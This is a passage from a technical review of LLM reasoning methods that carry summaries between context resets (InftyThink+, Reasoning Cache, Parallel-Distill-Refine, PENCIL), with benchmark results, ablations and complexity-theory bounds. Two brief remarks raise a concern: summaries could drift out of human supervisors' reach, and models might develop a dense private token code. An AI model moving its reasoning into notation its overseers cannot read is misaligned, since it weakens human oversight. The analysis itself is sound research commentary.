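InftyThink's own experiments are more informative on this point because both models being compared reason in rounds. In the main method, every training summary covers the whole trace so far. When Yan and colleagues instead trained the 1.5B model on summaries of only the latest segment, its AIME 2024 score dropped from 26.0% to 19.5%, losing about two-thirds of the gain over the baseline. Conclusions from early segments were evidently still useful several resets later.

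The choice of summarizer made less difference. Using a 1.5B model instead of the 70B one to write the training summaries lowered the score by 2.5 points on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on GPQA-Diamond, where separate training runs differ by one or two. Yan and colleagues call this negligible, which slightly understates the drop.

Segments could also be shorter. Given up to 50 rounds, the 7B model scored 44.4% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 2K tokens per segment, 40.0% with 4K and 39.4% with 6K. Delethink did clearly worse with 2K chunks. The models and training differ, but a written summary may allow smaller steps than a copied tail, since a long derivation doesn't have to fit in the last thousand tokens.

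### Adding reinforcement learning

Imitation teaches a model to write summaries that look like the examples, whether or not they help it reach the answer. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore added reinforcement learning in *InftyThink+*, which they released in February and presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

Training still begins with imitation, now on 114,000 traces with segments of up to 6K tokens and summaries of up to 1K. The summarizer, the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reads only the latest segment and the previous summary. The earlier method's summarizer read the whole trace, so a model that imitates its summaries may learn to include details it can no longer see and would have to make up.

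The second stage closely follows Delethink's set-up, with the same 1.5B model, the same problems and eight traces per question. A trace consists of up to five rounds and gets a single reward. The basic version rewards only correctness:

R_task = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

An optional second factor favours traces with fewer rounds:

R_eff = 1 − ((n − 1)/φ)²

Here n is the number of rounds in the trace and φ is the maximum allowed. When both rewards are used, the total reward is R_task × R_eff, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however few rounds it takes. With φ = 5, a correct answer earns 1 if it takes one round, 0.96 for two, 0.84 for three, 0.64 for four and 0.36 for five. With linear and logarithmic penalties, which are harsher on the second and third rounds, the model learned to stop too soon and its accuracy fell late in training.

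As in Delethink, all tokens in a trace share one advantage, and the summaries are not scored separately. Training skips a summary's tokens when they reappear as input to the next round, so each summary counts only once, as model output.

### Results against single-context training

Yan and colleagues trained the single-context baseline in the same two stages, using uncut traces for the imitation stage. The table's last column shows the average number of tokens per answer on AIME 2024, and the other figures are percent accuracy after reinforcement learning.

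| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, single context | 38.8 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 18.3K |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, InftyThink+ | 50.9 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 23.4K |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, InftyThink+ rewarded for fewer rounds | 44.0 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 13.1K |
| Qwen3-4B, single context | 50.3 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 17.2K |
| Qwen3-4B, InftyThink+ | 52.3 | 39.5 | 49.0 | 21.4K |
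| Qwen3-4B, InftyThink+ rewarded for fewer rounds | 49.1 | 36.8 | 48.2 | 13.5K |

The 21% improvement on AIME 2024 reported in the abstract is a rise of about 21 percentage points during reinforcement learning, from 29.5% to 50.9%. The lead over the trained baseline is 12 points for the 1.5B model and only two for Qwen3-4B. Before reinforcement learning, the 4B model did about equally well in both arrangements, averaging 53.8% over four benchmarks in a single context and 53.7% in rounds.

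The token limits were again higher for reasoning in rounds. During reinforcement learning, a single-context trace could have up to 30,720 tokens, while an InftyThink+ trace could have five rounds of 10,240, or 51,200 in total. In the evaluation, the limits were 32K for a single context and ten rounds of 8K, or 80K in total, for InftyThink+. On the HMMT contest of November 2025, the 1.5B model reasoning in rounds averaged 43K tokens, which exceeds the single-context limit, and scored 21.7%, compared with 16.4% for the single-context model.

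The version with the reward for fewer rounds is a rough control for length. With this reward, the 1.5B model wrote about 5,000 fewer tokens than the single-context baseline on AIME 2024 and still scored five points higher, so extra length can't account for its whole advantage. The 4B model with the same reward scored one point below its baseline, so its two-point lead in the basic version may come only from longer reasoning.

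Yan and colleagues also plot InftyThink+ above Delethink throughout training and describe the comparison as like for like. However, Delethink was trained with a budget of 24K tokens and without the imitation stage. It scores 35% on AIME 2025 with up to 128K tokens, close to the 35.8% that InftyThink+ scores.

The time savings are clearer when the model answers questions than in training. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model took 103 seconds per answer in rounds and 175 in a single context, even though it wrote more in rounds. The figures for training vary within the paper. The speed-up is 18.2% in the introduction, but in the analysis steps take 225 seconds instead of 300, which is 25% less. The baseline in an appendix is 325 seconds, which would make the reduction 31%. With the reward for fewer rounds, steps shortened to 175 seconds by the end of training.

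Yan and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with a maximum of 3, 5 or 10 rounds, and it generally did worst on the AIME exams with 3. It also tended to do better with segments of 8K tokens than with 4K. The earlier result that 2K segments were as good as 6K came from training by imitation alone, and it doesn't seem to hold once the model has learned to use its rounds.

### Whose summary is it?

Three ablations aim to separate the effects of reinforcement learning on how the model breaks off, summarizes and resumes. They also bear on whether the summary is a general record that any competent reader could use or is fitted to the model that wrote it.

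To test how much the timing of breaks matters, Yan and colleagues interrupted the 1.5B model for each summary instead of letting it choose when to stop. The breaks came either after exactly 5,000 tokens or at a random point between 3,000 and 6,000. Before reinforcement learning, this lowered the AIME 2024 score by about one point. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.9% when it chose its own breaks, 48.4% with fixed breaks and 47.9% with random ones. The trained model had evidently learned something about where to stop, or had at least adapted to its own stopping points. But even with random breaks it scored nine points above the single-context baseline, so good timing explains little of its lead.

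They then had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write the summaries instead of the model. Its summaries raised the AIME 2024 score from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% after training. Each score averages 960 answers, so sampling noise could shift these differences by a point or two. The same reversal appeared on AIME 2025 and on AMC23, from an easier contest, which makes it more credible.

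The reversal has two possible explanations. The model may have become a better summarizer than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in which case its summaries should help other models too. Or training may have fitted it to its own summaries, making those from other models harder for it to use. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation, a close fit between how the model writes summaries and how it reads them. They also argue theoretically that the best summary differs between models because models need different information to continue, but they assume this difference rather than derive it.

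Giving the trained model's summaries to a different model could help decide between the two. Yan and colleagues did this with the ordinary R1-Distill 1.5B, which took over after round 1, 2, 3 or 4 and finished the problem in a single context. It solved some additional problems from the early summaries, but it did worse than the trained model continuing from its own, and it gained almost nothing from summaries after the second round. They conclude that a model has to learn how to resume from a summary. That may be true, but R1-Distill 1.5B is also a much weaker reasoner than the trained model, and the problems still unsolved after two rounds are the hard ones. A fairer test would have used the single-context model after its own reinforcement learning.

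These results suggest that the summaries work mainly as a general record that different models can write and use. When a model that took no part in the reinforcement learning writes them, scores fall by one to three points, and a model never trained with summaries can get some use out of them. A smaller part of their value seems to depend on which model wrote them, and that part appeared only with reinforcement learning. If it grew with further training, the summaries could also become harder for a human supervisor to follow, though nobody tested human readers in these experiments.

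Yan and colleagues acknowledge that plain text is a loose format for a state. A list of findings doesn't mark which are proved and which are tentative, so the model has to work that out again in every round, as it did with Aya's walk. They also say the method assumes that reasoning falls into "relatively independent stages", each of which a summary can capture. They think this suits mathematics and planning under several constraints, but expect the method to help less where the reasoning is highly entangled or has no clear boundaries between stages. Their benchmarks are mathematics contests, science questions and short programming tasks, so how much it would lose on entangled problems is still unknown.

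## Summarizing whole attempts and trying again

Delethink and InftyThink interrupt a model partway through its work, so the model has to continue an unfinished argument in the next chunk. Other methods let the model finish an attempt and reach an answer, then start a new attempt at the same problem with a summary of the previous one.

This is a weaker test of short-step decomposition, because any single round may solve the whole problem. If a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in twelve attempts is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. A method that recognized the correct answer and kept it would score 93% even if no line of reasoning continued from one round to the next. The rounds are also long, at up to 16K tokens, twice Delethink's usual chunk. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for short-step decomposition unless the digest helps more than another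 attempt would.

### Reasoning Cache

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, describe a method that works in rounds:

- The model reads the problem and the current cache, which is empty at first, and writes an attempt of up to 16K tokens.
- The same model reads the attempt and the old cache and writes a new cache of up to 2,048 tokens. The prompt asks for no more than two paragraphs and forbids any new reasoning.
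- A program discards the attempt, and the next round starts from the problem and the new cache.

Only the answer from the last round counts. The prompt suggests ways to use the cache, such as checking the earlier solution, trying a different approach or continuing unfinished work. When Wu and colleagues had a language model classify the attempts, the most common use was checking, followed by trying a different approach. Very few attempts ignored the cache.

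The method relies on an asymmetry between summarizing and generating. A model can usually summarize an attempt well even when it can't solve the problem, and it is more likely to find the answer from such a summary than from scratch. Without extra training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 39.8% to 56.7% on the November 2025 HMMT contest over twelve attempts. The gain was smaller with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialist reasoning model that sometimes ignored the cache or left key details out of it.

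The attempts can't be very short. With a limit of 8K tokens, about 20% of them hit the limit and accuracy barely changed. With 4K, nearly half hit it and accuracy fell substantially. Wu and colleagues explain that a summary of so little work records only shallow progress, so the model tends to start again. InftyThink worked with 2K segments after training, so training may matter here. But untrained Reasoning Cache works well only when most attempts reach an answer, which makes it poor evidence for short steps.

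### Training one attempt at a time

Reasoning Cache can reward each attempt separately because each one ends in an answer, whereas InftyThink+ gives a whole chain of rounds one reward. For every training problem, the model first produces a chain of three attempts and three summaries. The program picks two of the summaries, and the model writes eight new attempts from each. An attempt earns a reward if its answer is correct, and training compares it with the other seven that started from the same summary. Training therefore favours attempts that make better use of the summary. No scored attempt exceeds 16K tokens.

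A replay buffer, which stores summaries from earlier chains, lets the model also practice later rounds. From the second pass through the problems, new chains start from stored summaries, so each pass can extend a chain by three attempts. The second stage of training raised the AIME 2025 score with 192K tokens by 9.4 points with the buffer and by about 4 without it.

Training does not reward the summaries. Wu and colleagues tried scoring each summary by how often the next attempts succeeded, but the resulting model was no better than the untrained one. Under that scoring, a faithful summary scores zero if the problem is so hard that every following attempt fails. The training also gives an attempt no credit for groundwork that only a later attempt can use, a limitation they acknowledge. It therefore teaches the model to solve the whole problem in every round, which is very different from the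 division of labour in Ought's proposal.

The table gives percent accuracy. The methods with repeated attempts had 192K tokens for the first two benchmarks and 256K for the others. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad problems with checkable answers, and FrontierScience has expert-written science problems. In Self-Refine, the model reads its full previous attempt instead of a summary, then criticizes and improves that attempt.

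| Model and method | AIME 2025 | HMMT Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, single context, 16K | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Same, after ordinary reinforcement learning, 32K | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, single context, 81K | 81.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |
| Self-Refine, untrained | 53.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 27.8 |
| Self-Refine, trained for it | 60.4 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 33.5 |
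| Reasoning Cache, untrained | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Reasoning Cache, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Reasoning Cache, trained for it | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

The gains continue far beyond the length of a training attempt. On HMMT, the trained model scores about 40% with 16K tokens, 66.3% with 192K, and nearly 70% with 512K, or 32 attempts. Most of the improvement comes in the first twelve attempts.

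It also beats Qwen3-4B-Thinking on three of the four benchmarks, but with a token limit two to three times as high. Its lead on HMMT is only about one problem, and it trails by six points on AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues consider AIME the benchmark most likely to have leaked into the models' training data.

The original model is hard to compare at equal length because over 99% of its single-context traces stop within 16K tokens. With budget forcing, it reached 46.7% on HMMT.

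Proofs are a harder test than contest answers because the whole argument has to be valid. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used Reasoning Cache to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. It did about as well on the first attempt as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and better on every later attempt. Retrying raised their final model's grade on IMO-ProofBench only modestly, from 40.0% to 44.0%, while using two and a half times as many tokens.

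### Two attempts joined by a cache

Wu and colleagues print in full one pair of attempts at a geometry problem. ABCD and CEFG are squares with AB = 1, E is on side BC, and C is on segment DG. The centre of the circle through A, E and G lies on line AD. The task is to find FG.

In the first attempt, the model put A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (1, 1), D at (0, 1) and E at (1, e). The small square then has side 1 − e and two possible orientations. In one, G is (e, 1), and C can be on DG only if e = 1, which shrinks the square to a point. In the other, G should be (2 − e, 1), but the model wrote (2 − e, 2e − 1). From there it again found only e = 1, and it guessed √2 because that looked like the answer to similar problems.

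| The cache contained | Was it right? |
|---|---|
| The coordinates, with E at (1, e) | Yes |
| One orientation works only if e = 1 | Yes, and it rules out half the search |
| G is (2 − e, 2e − 1) in the other orientation | No |
| The conditions allow no proper square | No, this follows from the wrong G |
| FG = √2, without a complete derivation | No |

The model began its second attempt by accepting that the earlier work had found only e = 1. It derived the same wrong G and got stuck at the same point. Then it worked out G a second way and got (2 − e, 1), which puts C on DG for every e. The condition on the circle's centre became e³ − 5e² + 5e − 1 = 0, or (e − 1)(e² − 4e + 1) = 0. The only root strictly between 0 and 1 is e = 2 − √3, so FG = √3 − 1, about 0.73.

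The model recovered because it redid everything, so the cache saved it very little work. An independent second attempt might have gone just as well. A better cache would have kept the coordinates and the excluded orientation, and marked the formula for G as unchecked. It could also have ruled out √2, because CE is part of a side of length 1.

If the model had trusted the cache, it would have carried the wrong G forward, and the summary prompt does not let the model correct an error between attempts. Cao and Xie later saw this happen on Futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, where the cache carried a false "no solution" verdict from one attempt to the next.

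### Parallel drafts and a shared workspace

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) introduces Parallel-Distill-Refine, in which each round produces several drafts instead of one. The model distills them into a workspace of limited size, and every draft in the next round starts from the problem and that workspace. A run might have eight drafts, then four, then one final draft. The workspace is either a summary of all the drafts or a few of the drafts. In both cases, a program first removes the thinking, so only the written solutions can carry over to the next round.

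Sequential Refinement is the version with one draft per round. The model reads its previous solution and tries to improve it, without a separate workspace.

Madaan and colleagues count tokens in two ways. The sequential budget covers only the path that leads to the final answer, which is a rough measure of waiting time. The total budget includes all the parallel drafts. With a sequential budget of 49K tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini had these accuracies:

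| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single context | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| Sequential Refinement | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine | 86.7% | 82.9% |

The budgets are less equal than they look, because o3-mini was limited to 26,624 tokens per generation, so a single trace could not have used all 49K, and because the parallel drafts are not counted. When both methods used 442K total tokens on AIME 2024, Sequential Refinement scored 90.4% and Parallel-Distill-Refine scored 90.6%. The parallel version needed only 172K sequential tokens, so its benefit there was speed. Across the other settings, Sequential Refinement made better use of total tokens with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Parallel-Distill-Refine did with o3-mini.

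Madaan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for the procedure. Half of each training batch was ordinary single traces. In the other half, the model wrote four drafts, distilled them and refined one answer. The table gives accuracy first in a single context and then with Parallel-Distill-Refine, at a sequential budget of 64K tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
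| Imitation only | 47.5 → 62.9 | 35.0 → 47.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.5 → 75.8 | 59.6 → 65.8 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 69.6 → 79.2 | 57.5 → 67.5 |
| Ordinary, then mixed | 70.0 → 80.8 | 61.3 → 70.4 |

Most of the gain from Parallel-Distill-Refine appears without training the model to use it. The model in the last row scores about five points higher than the one with ordinary training when both use the procedure, but its single-context scores also rose, so some of that improvement may come from the additional training.

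Using earlier attempts seems to be a partly separate skill from solving a problem in one attempt. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that repeatedly combines whole solutions, and reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can make the method's results worse. Using the same method, Wu and colleagues saw the HMMT score drop slightly after ordinary reinforcement learning, from 66.3% to 64.8%, while their cache-trained model reached 70.2%.

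### The cache or the extra tries?

Wu and colleagues compared Reasoning Cache with a majority vote over independent attempts on IMO-AnswerBench. Both methods had a budget of 256K tokens, split into sixteen rounds with a cache or sixteen separate attempts of 16K tokens. The vote was clearly less accurate, both before and after training, so more samples and a vote can't explain the whole gain. But a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reach is lost in a vote, while a model with a cache can check a candidate answer and keep it. The cache could therefore improve accuracy by helping the model choose among answers, even if no partial result builds up from round to round.

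Including more than the final answer in the summary seems to help. Accuracy was lower when the cache held only the answer, and highest with summaries of two paragraphs or more. Passing on the full attempt, as Self-Refine does, also worked less well than passing on a good summary. In the table above, Self-Refine trails Reasoning Cache by five to seven points on HMMT, with or without training. Discarding the original text evidently did no harm, although Self-Refine also made the model work in contexts of up to 32K tokens, twice the usual length. *PaCoRe* (2026), which trains a method similar to Parallel-Distill-Refine, also reports that HMMT accuracy falls at larger budgets if the messages between rounds are not compacted.

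Madaan and colleagues kept the number of drafts fixed and changed only what entered the workspace. With the largest thinking budget on AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 72.1% when the workspace held two random drafts and 83.5% when it held a summary of all of them. Extra sampling can't explain that difference, but a summary of many drafts can also reveal which answer is most common, which two random drafts can't. When only incorrect drafts entered the workspace, accuracy fell sharply, and more for o3-mini than for Gemini, which shows that the models use what they are given even when it is wrong.

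They also looked closely at four AIME 2024 questions that Gemini usually missed, using 32 drafts in the first round:

- On one question, three of the 32 drafts were correct, and the final answer was correct in 10 of 16 runs.
- On another, three drafts were again correct, but only 3 of 16 runs were.
- On the remaining two, no draft was correct and neither was any final answer.

The procedure seems better at promoting a rare correct answer than at producing one that no attempt has reached, though four questions are very few to judge from. On one of the last two questions, a smaller run had succeeded once in 16 tries. Madaan and colleagues suspect "summary drift", in which a summary overemphasizes a wrong pattern and later rounds reinforce it.

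The best evidence that a cache can lead to new answers comes from problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 256 independent attempts. Wu and colleagues ran Reasoning Cache on these problems with 256K tokens per run. With sixteen runs per problem, the untrained model solved 20% of them at least once and the trained model nearly 35%. Sixteen runs of sixteen rounds are also 256 attempts, so the amount of sampling is about the same. However, the model may have failed some of these problems the first time by chance. If each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of success, all 256 fail 37% of the time, and a new batch of 256 has a 63% chance of at least one success. A second independent batch would show how much of the 20% is luck. The trained model would need its own batch, because training may have improved its independent attempts as well.

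A larger test is less favourable to the cache. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) gave models 60 attempts per problem without further training, either in sequence with a cache or independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, regardless of whether the correct answer could be picked out. With GPT-OSS 120B alone, neither Reasoning Cache nor the other sequential methods consistently beat independent attempts.

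Rance and colleagues attribute this to attractors, groups of similar answers that a chain rarely leaves. On IMO-AnswerBench, half of GPT-OSS 120B's Reasoning Cache chains were in an attractor within four attempts. An attractor can be a correct answer, but many chains had settled on a wrong one. Picking one of three models at random for each call cut the share of chains in an attractor from 50% to 30%, and in almost every setting the mixed chains then covered more problems than independent attempts by the same mixture. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also found that nearly all the information gained from revising an answer comes in the first revision, and recommends using further compute for independent samples or outside checks.

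These results are compatible if a cache mainly helps a model check and select answers, and only sometimes helps it find an answer it would not have found alone. That help is useful, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning breaks into short steps. Like Yan and colleagues with InftyThink, Wu and colleagues expect their method to suit problems with parts that can be summarized in a few sentences. They expect it to do worse on long searches, because the cache would have to list everything the model has already tried.

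## How much a carried-over state must hold

Wu and colleagues' worry about long searches applies to only some of them, because a long search doesn't always need much memory. Someone opening a six-digit combination lock by trial and error may need a million attempts, but if they go in numerical order, the last number they tried is a complete record. At 418,233, they know that every lower number has failed. If they instead try numbers as they come to mind, they have to keep a list of the ones they've tried.

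### Time and space

Computer scientists measure the time and space of a computation separately. Their standard model is the Turing machine, which has a finite set of internal states and a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, moves the head by at most one cell and changes its internal state according to a fixed table. The time of a computation is the number of steps, and its space is the number of cells it uses. Space can't grow faster than time, because the head reaches at most one new cell per step. It can be far smaller, though, because the machine can reuse cells.

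A model that reasons in a single context can't overwrite anything, so a long computation fills a long context even if it needs very little memory. Resetting the context and carrying over only the current state lets the model reuse the space. In theory, keeping that state up to date doesn't require the model to write far more text.

### What the theorems prove

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can carry out any Turing machine's computation in chunks, with a summary carried from each chunk to the next. The total number of tokens is proportional to the machine's running time, while the context length is proportional only to the memory the machine uses.

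Stated formally, let M be a Turing machine and ŝ a limit on its space. There is a transformer, with depth and width of order log ŝ, that gives the same output as M on every input w for which M halts within that limit. If M takes t steps and uses s cells on w, then:

- all the chunks together have O(t + |w|) tokens;
- no single chunk has more than O(s) tokens.

Here |w| is the length of the input, and O(x) means at most a fixed multiple of x. In the proof, each reasoning token records one step of the machine. The model reads a tape cell by finding the latest token that records a write to it. A summary lists the tape's contents, the head's position and the internal state, which are all the machine needs to continue.

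The timing of the summaries keeps both the total token count and the context length low. If the state takes 1,000 tokens to write down and the computation has a million steps of one token each, a summary after every step would add a billion tokens. A summary after every 1,000 steps adds only a million, which doubles the total, and the context never exceeds about 3,000 tokens (the old state, the new steps and the new state). In the proof, the model therefore reasons for about as many tokens as the last summary contains, then writes a new one.

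Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, had already proved the same bounds on tokens and context. In their method, the model marks where a sub-computation begins and writes the result when it ends. A program then deletes the intermediate steps and keeps the result. Sub-computations can be nested, like function calls. The table compares the proofs, where t̂ is the time limit.

| Proof | Tokens written | Longest context | Depth and width of the network | Numerical precision |
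|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought (2026) | O(t) | O(t) | O(log t̂) | O(log log t̂) |
| PENCIL (2025) | O(t) | O(s) | Fixed | O(log ŝ) |
| Summarized chain of thought (2026) | O(t) | O(s) | O(log ŝ) | O(log log ŝ) |

The 2025 proof needs only one network size, but it assumes that numerical precision grows with the space and that attention ignores all but the best-matching tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein use ordinary attention and round the numbers. They estimate that the 16-bit format common in practice would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

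A computation can need far more time than space. One of Yang and colleagues' test problems is to decide whether a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true. With ten variables, the longest context falls from 151,661 tokens to 649 when the program deletes finished branches. The model still has to write out the whole search, which in the worst case doubles in length with each extra variable.

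Yang and colleagues also define what a state has to preserve. Their state function is a rule for shortening text that meets three conditions:

- The next token is the same whether the model reads the full text or only its state.
- If two texts have the same state, they still have the same state after an identical continuation.
- Shortening a state a second time changes nothing.

The rest of the computation is therefore the same whether it continues from the state or from the full history. Cao and Xie's criterion for a good summary is a looser version of this, since it requires only that the probabilities be nearly the same.

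### From proof to training

In these proofs, the mathematician sets the network's weights by hand for a machine whose program is already known. Training may never find such weights. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on finite automata (simple machines without a tape), even though their results also cover these machines.

The theorems also hold for every computation, including those whose memory needs grow as fast as their running time, so they are not evidence that hard problems divide into short steps in any useful sense. It was already clear that computations can be divided very finely, since a single step of a Turing machine reads only one symbol per tape. It remains an open question how much memory, s, is needed for the problems people care about.

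Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on traces from search programs. On Einstein's puzzle, where the solver works out the owners, colours and pets of five houses from clues, a model with 25 million parameters got 97% right with deletion and 25% without. But both versions had a context of 2,048 tokens, and the full traces run to as many as 151,000, so the version without deletion lost most of its training text. A fairer test gave both versions unlimited context on small logical formulas. The version with deletion still learned faster, though this test compared the computation needed for training.

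Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiment is more informative. It used 3.8 million difficult puzzles for training and about 420,000 for testing. A conventional program solves each puzzle by picking the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, trying those digits in increasing order, and returning to its last open choice when it reaches a contradiction. The models learn to imitate the program's log. In the version with resets, the log is interrupted about every 512 tokens by a summary, which lists the given digits and, for each cell on the current search path, the digits still to try. Because the program works in a fixed order, the summary fully records what has failed, as with the lock. A Sudoku has 81 cells with at most nine digits each, so the state can't exceed about 810 tokens, however long the search takes.

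A six-layer model with 19 million parameters learned this well. The same network trained in a single context, on puzzles of up to 16,384 tokens, began to fail well before that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem. Higher numerical precision made no difference, and longer training helped mainly on the shorter puzzles. The single context therefore needed a larger network, which fits the 2026 theorems. Brösamle and Eckstein ran most of these configurations only once, and caution that other training settings might make the smaller network work.

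They then trained a 12-layer model with resets on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which take between one and nine million tokens, at least 250 times the length of anything in its training. A million tokens means about 2,000 resets. To get through that many resets 92% of the time, a model can make a fatal mistake in no more than about one chunk in 25,000. At a loss of 2% per handover, as in the earlier invented example, it would almost never finish.

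Even thousands of handovers therefore do no harm in themselves if the state is complete. But the conditions were unusually good, because the state was small, a program could determine exactly what belonged in it, and the model was trained on billions of tokens of perfect examples. Nobody can write down the ideal state for an olympiad problem in advance.

### A walk with almost no memory

Madaan and colleagues point to a more extreme case from complexity theory, where the task is to decide whether a path connects vertices A and B in a graph with N vertices. One method is to start at A and keep moving to a random neighbour. If the walk reaches B, the two are connected, and if it hasn't reached B after a very long time, they probably aren't. The method has to store only the current vertex and the number of steps so far, which takes a number of bits proportional to log N.

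For a graph with 1,000 vertices and 2,000 edges, the numbers look like this:

- If a path exists, the expected number of steps to reach B is at most 2 × 2,000 × 999, or about 4 million. This is a standard bound for graphs whose edges run both ways.
- A walk of 8 million steps therefore misses a reachable B at most half the time, and ten such walks in a row all miss it less than once in a thousand.
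- The current vertex takes 10 bits to record, and a counter up to 80 million takes 27. The whole state is 37 bits, or two ordinary numbers.

A methodical search would mark each vertex it visited and look at each edge at most twice, so it would finish within 4,000 looks. To do this, it would have to carry a list of up to 1,000 vertices. The random walk carries only two numbers but may take 20,000 times as many steps.

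The graph must stay available, but it doesn't count as working memory because the walker only reads it. Delethink and InftyThink keep the question available in the same way. In Brösamle and Eckstein's version, each new chunk starts from the summary alone, so they count the input as part of the space. For this problem, their theorem guarantees only a context proportional to the size of the graph. Madaan and colleagues add that a model that already knew which vertices were neighbours, as it might with a network of facts, could do the walk without being given the graph.

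A small state doesn't make the reasoning shorter. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens needed by an idealized model in which only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part each time the model writes a token. The number must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges when the model decides whether one vertex in a graph can reach another, and at least in proportion to the input length when it decides whether a binary string has more ones than zeros. In the paper's tests, the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used roughly followed this pattern, and accuracy dropped substantially when the token limit was too low.

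These are limits on time. Counting the ones in a million-digit string takes a long trace, but the running count never needs more than 20 bits. So the fact that a problem takes long reasoning doesn't show that it needs a large state.

### When the facts don't merge

Other tasks need a state that grows. Suppose a model establishes k independent facts early on, each with 1,024 possible values, and needs all of them at the end. Each fact takes 10 bits, so there are 2^(10k) possible combinations. A state of b bits has only 2^b possible values, so if b is less than 10k, at least two combinations must lead to the same state. A model that reads only the state will continue the same way from both, and if they require different answers, it will get at least one wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues base their lower bounds on the same pigeonhole argument.

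The argument applies only if the facts have to stay separate. In the sum 17² + 23² + 38², the model could add each square to a running total, so the state stayed the same size however many squares there were. This worked because it was clear from the start that the squares only had to be added. Facts have to stay separate if a later stage will combine them in ways that can't yet be predicted.

The model can also derive a lost fact again, because the question is still in view, but this can take many tokens. Suppose a problem has 300 facts, each of which takes 500 tokens to derive and 20 tokens to write down with a label. Deriving them all takes 150,000 tokens, and a 4,000-token state has room for 200 of them. If the final stage tests ten candidate solutions against every fact, and each candidate depends on how the last one failed, the model has to derive the 100 missing facts ten times. That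 adds 500,000 tokens, more than three times the original work. A 6,000-token state would hold all 300 facts and avoid these extra tokens.

A denser notation would also let the state hold more facts, but would make it harder to read. Language models have vocabularies of well over 1,024 tokens, so a private code could record each fact as a single token and fit 4,000 of them into the same state. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that training with a limited context might push models in this direction, towards tokens that stand for broader ideas.

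### Information and work

In *InftyThink+*, Yan and colleagues give a mathematical account of what a summary should keep. They use the information bottleneck, a framework for compressing data while preserving whatever bears on some outcome. The best summary S is the one that minimizes

I(S; R | Q) − β × I(S; A | Q)

Q is the question, R is all the reasoning so far, and A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. I(X; Y | Q) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the question. The first term penalizes a summary for every detail of the reasoning it retains. The second rewards it for details that help predict whether the final answer will be correct, and β sets the trade-off between the two.

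Yan and colleagues use this to explain why imitation isn't enough. A model wrote their training summaries without information about whether the reasoning would end in a correct answer, so A had no influence on what the summaries kept. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on A, and the model has to continue from its own summaries. Their results fit this account. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME levelled off after a few rounds, but after training it kept improving in later rounds.

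However, the formula doesn't count the value of finished work, which is much of what a state preserves in mathematics. Mutual information measures only how much a summary reduces uncertainty. In the sum-of-squares example, if a model always works out 17² correctly, 289 carries no information for someone who knows the question. A summary that always contains 289 therefore scores zero on both terms, as an empty summary does, even though it saves the model a calculation. A summary can also score as well on the second term by showing that an attempt will fail as by helping it succeed.

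The reward doesn't have this flaw. A model that drops 289 has to use tokens to recompute it, so with a limited number of tokens it sometimes fails to reach the answer. Yan and colleagues are probably right that training on final answers improves summaries, but the time a state saves explains the improvement better than the information it contains does.

### The crossword test

Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task that would make Delethink fail and chose crosswords. The clues stay in view as part of the question, but a reset can delete words the model has already found. They took the puzzles from CrossWordBench, a public collection, and again ran GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 without extra training.

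They plot the scores in a chart and describe the results on 7 × 7 grids as "broadly comparable" to those in a single context. On 14 × 14 grids, both models did worse with Delethink. Some of their attempts still succeeded, which matters because reinforcement learning needs successes to build on.

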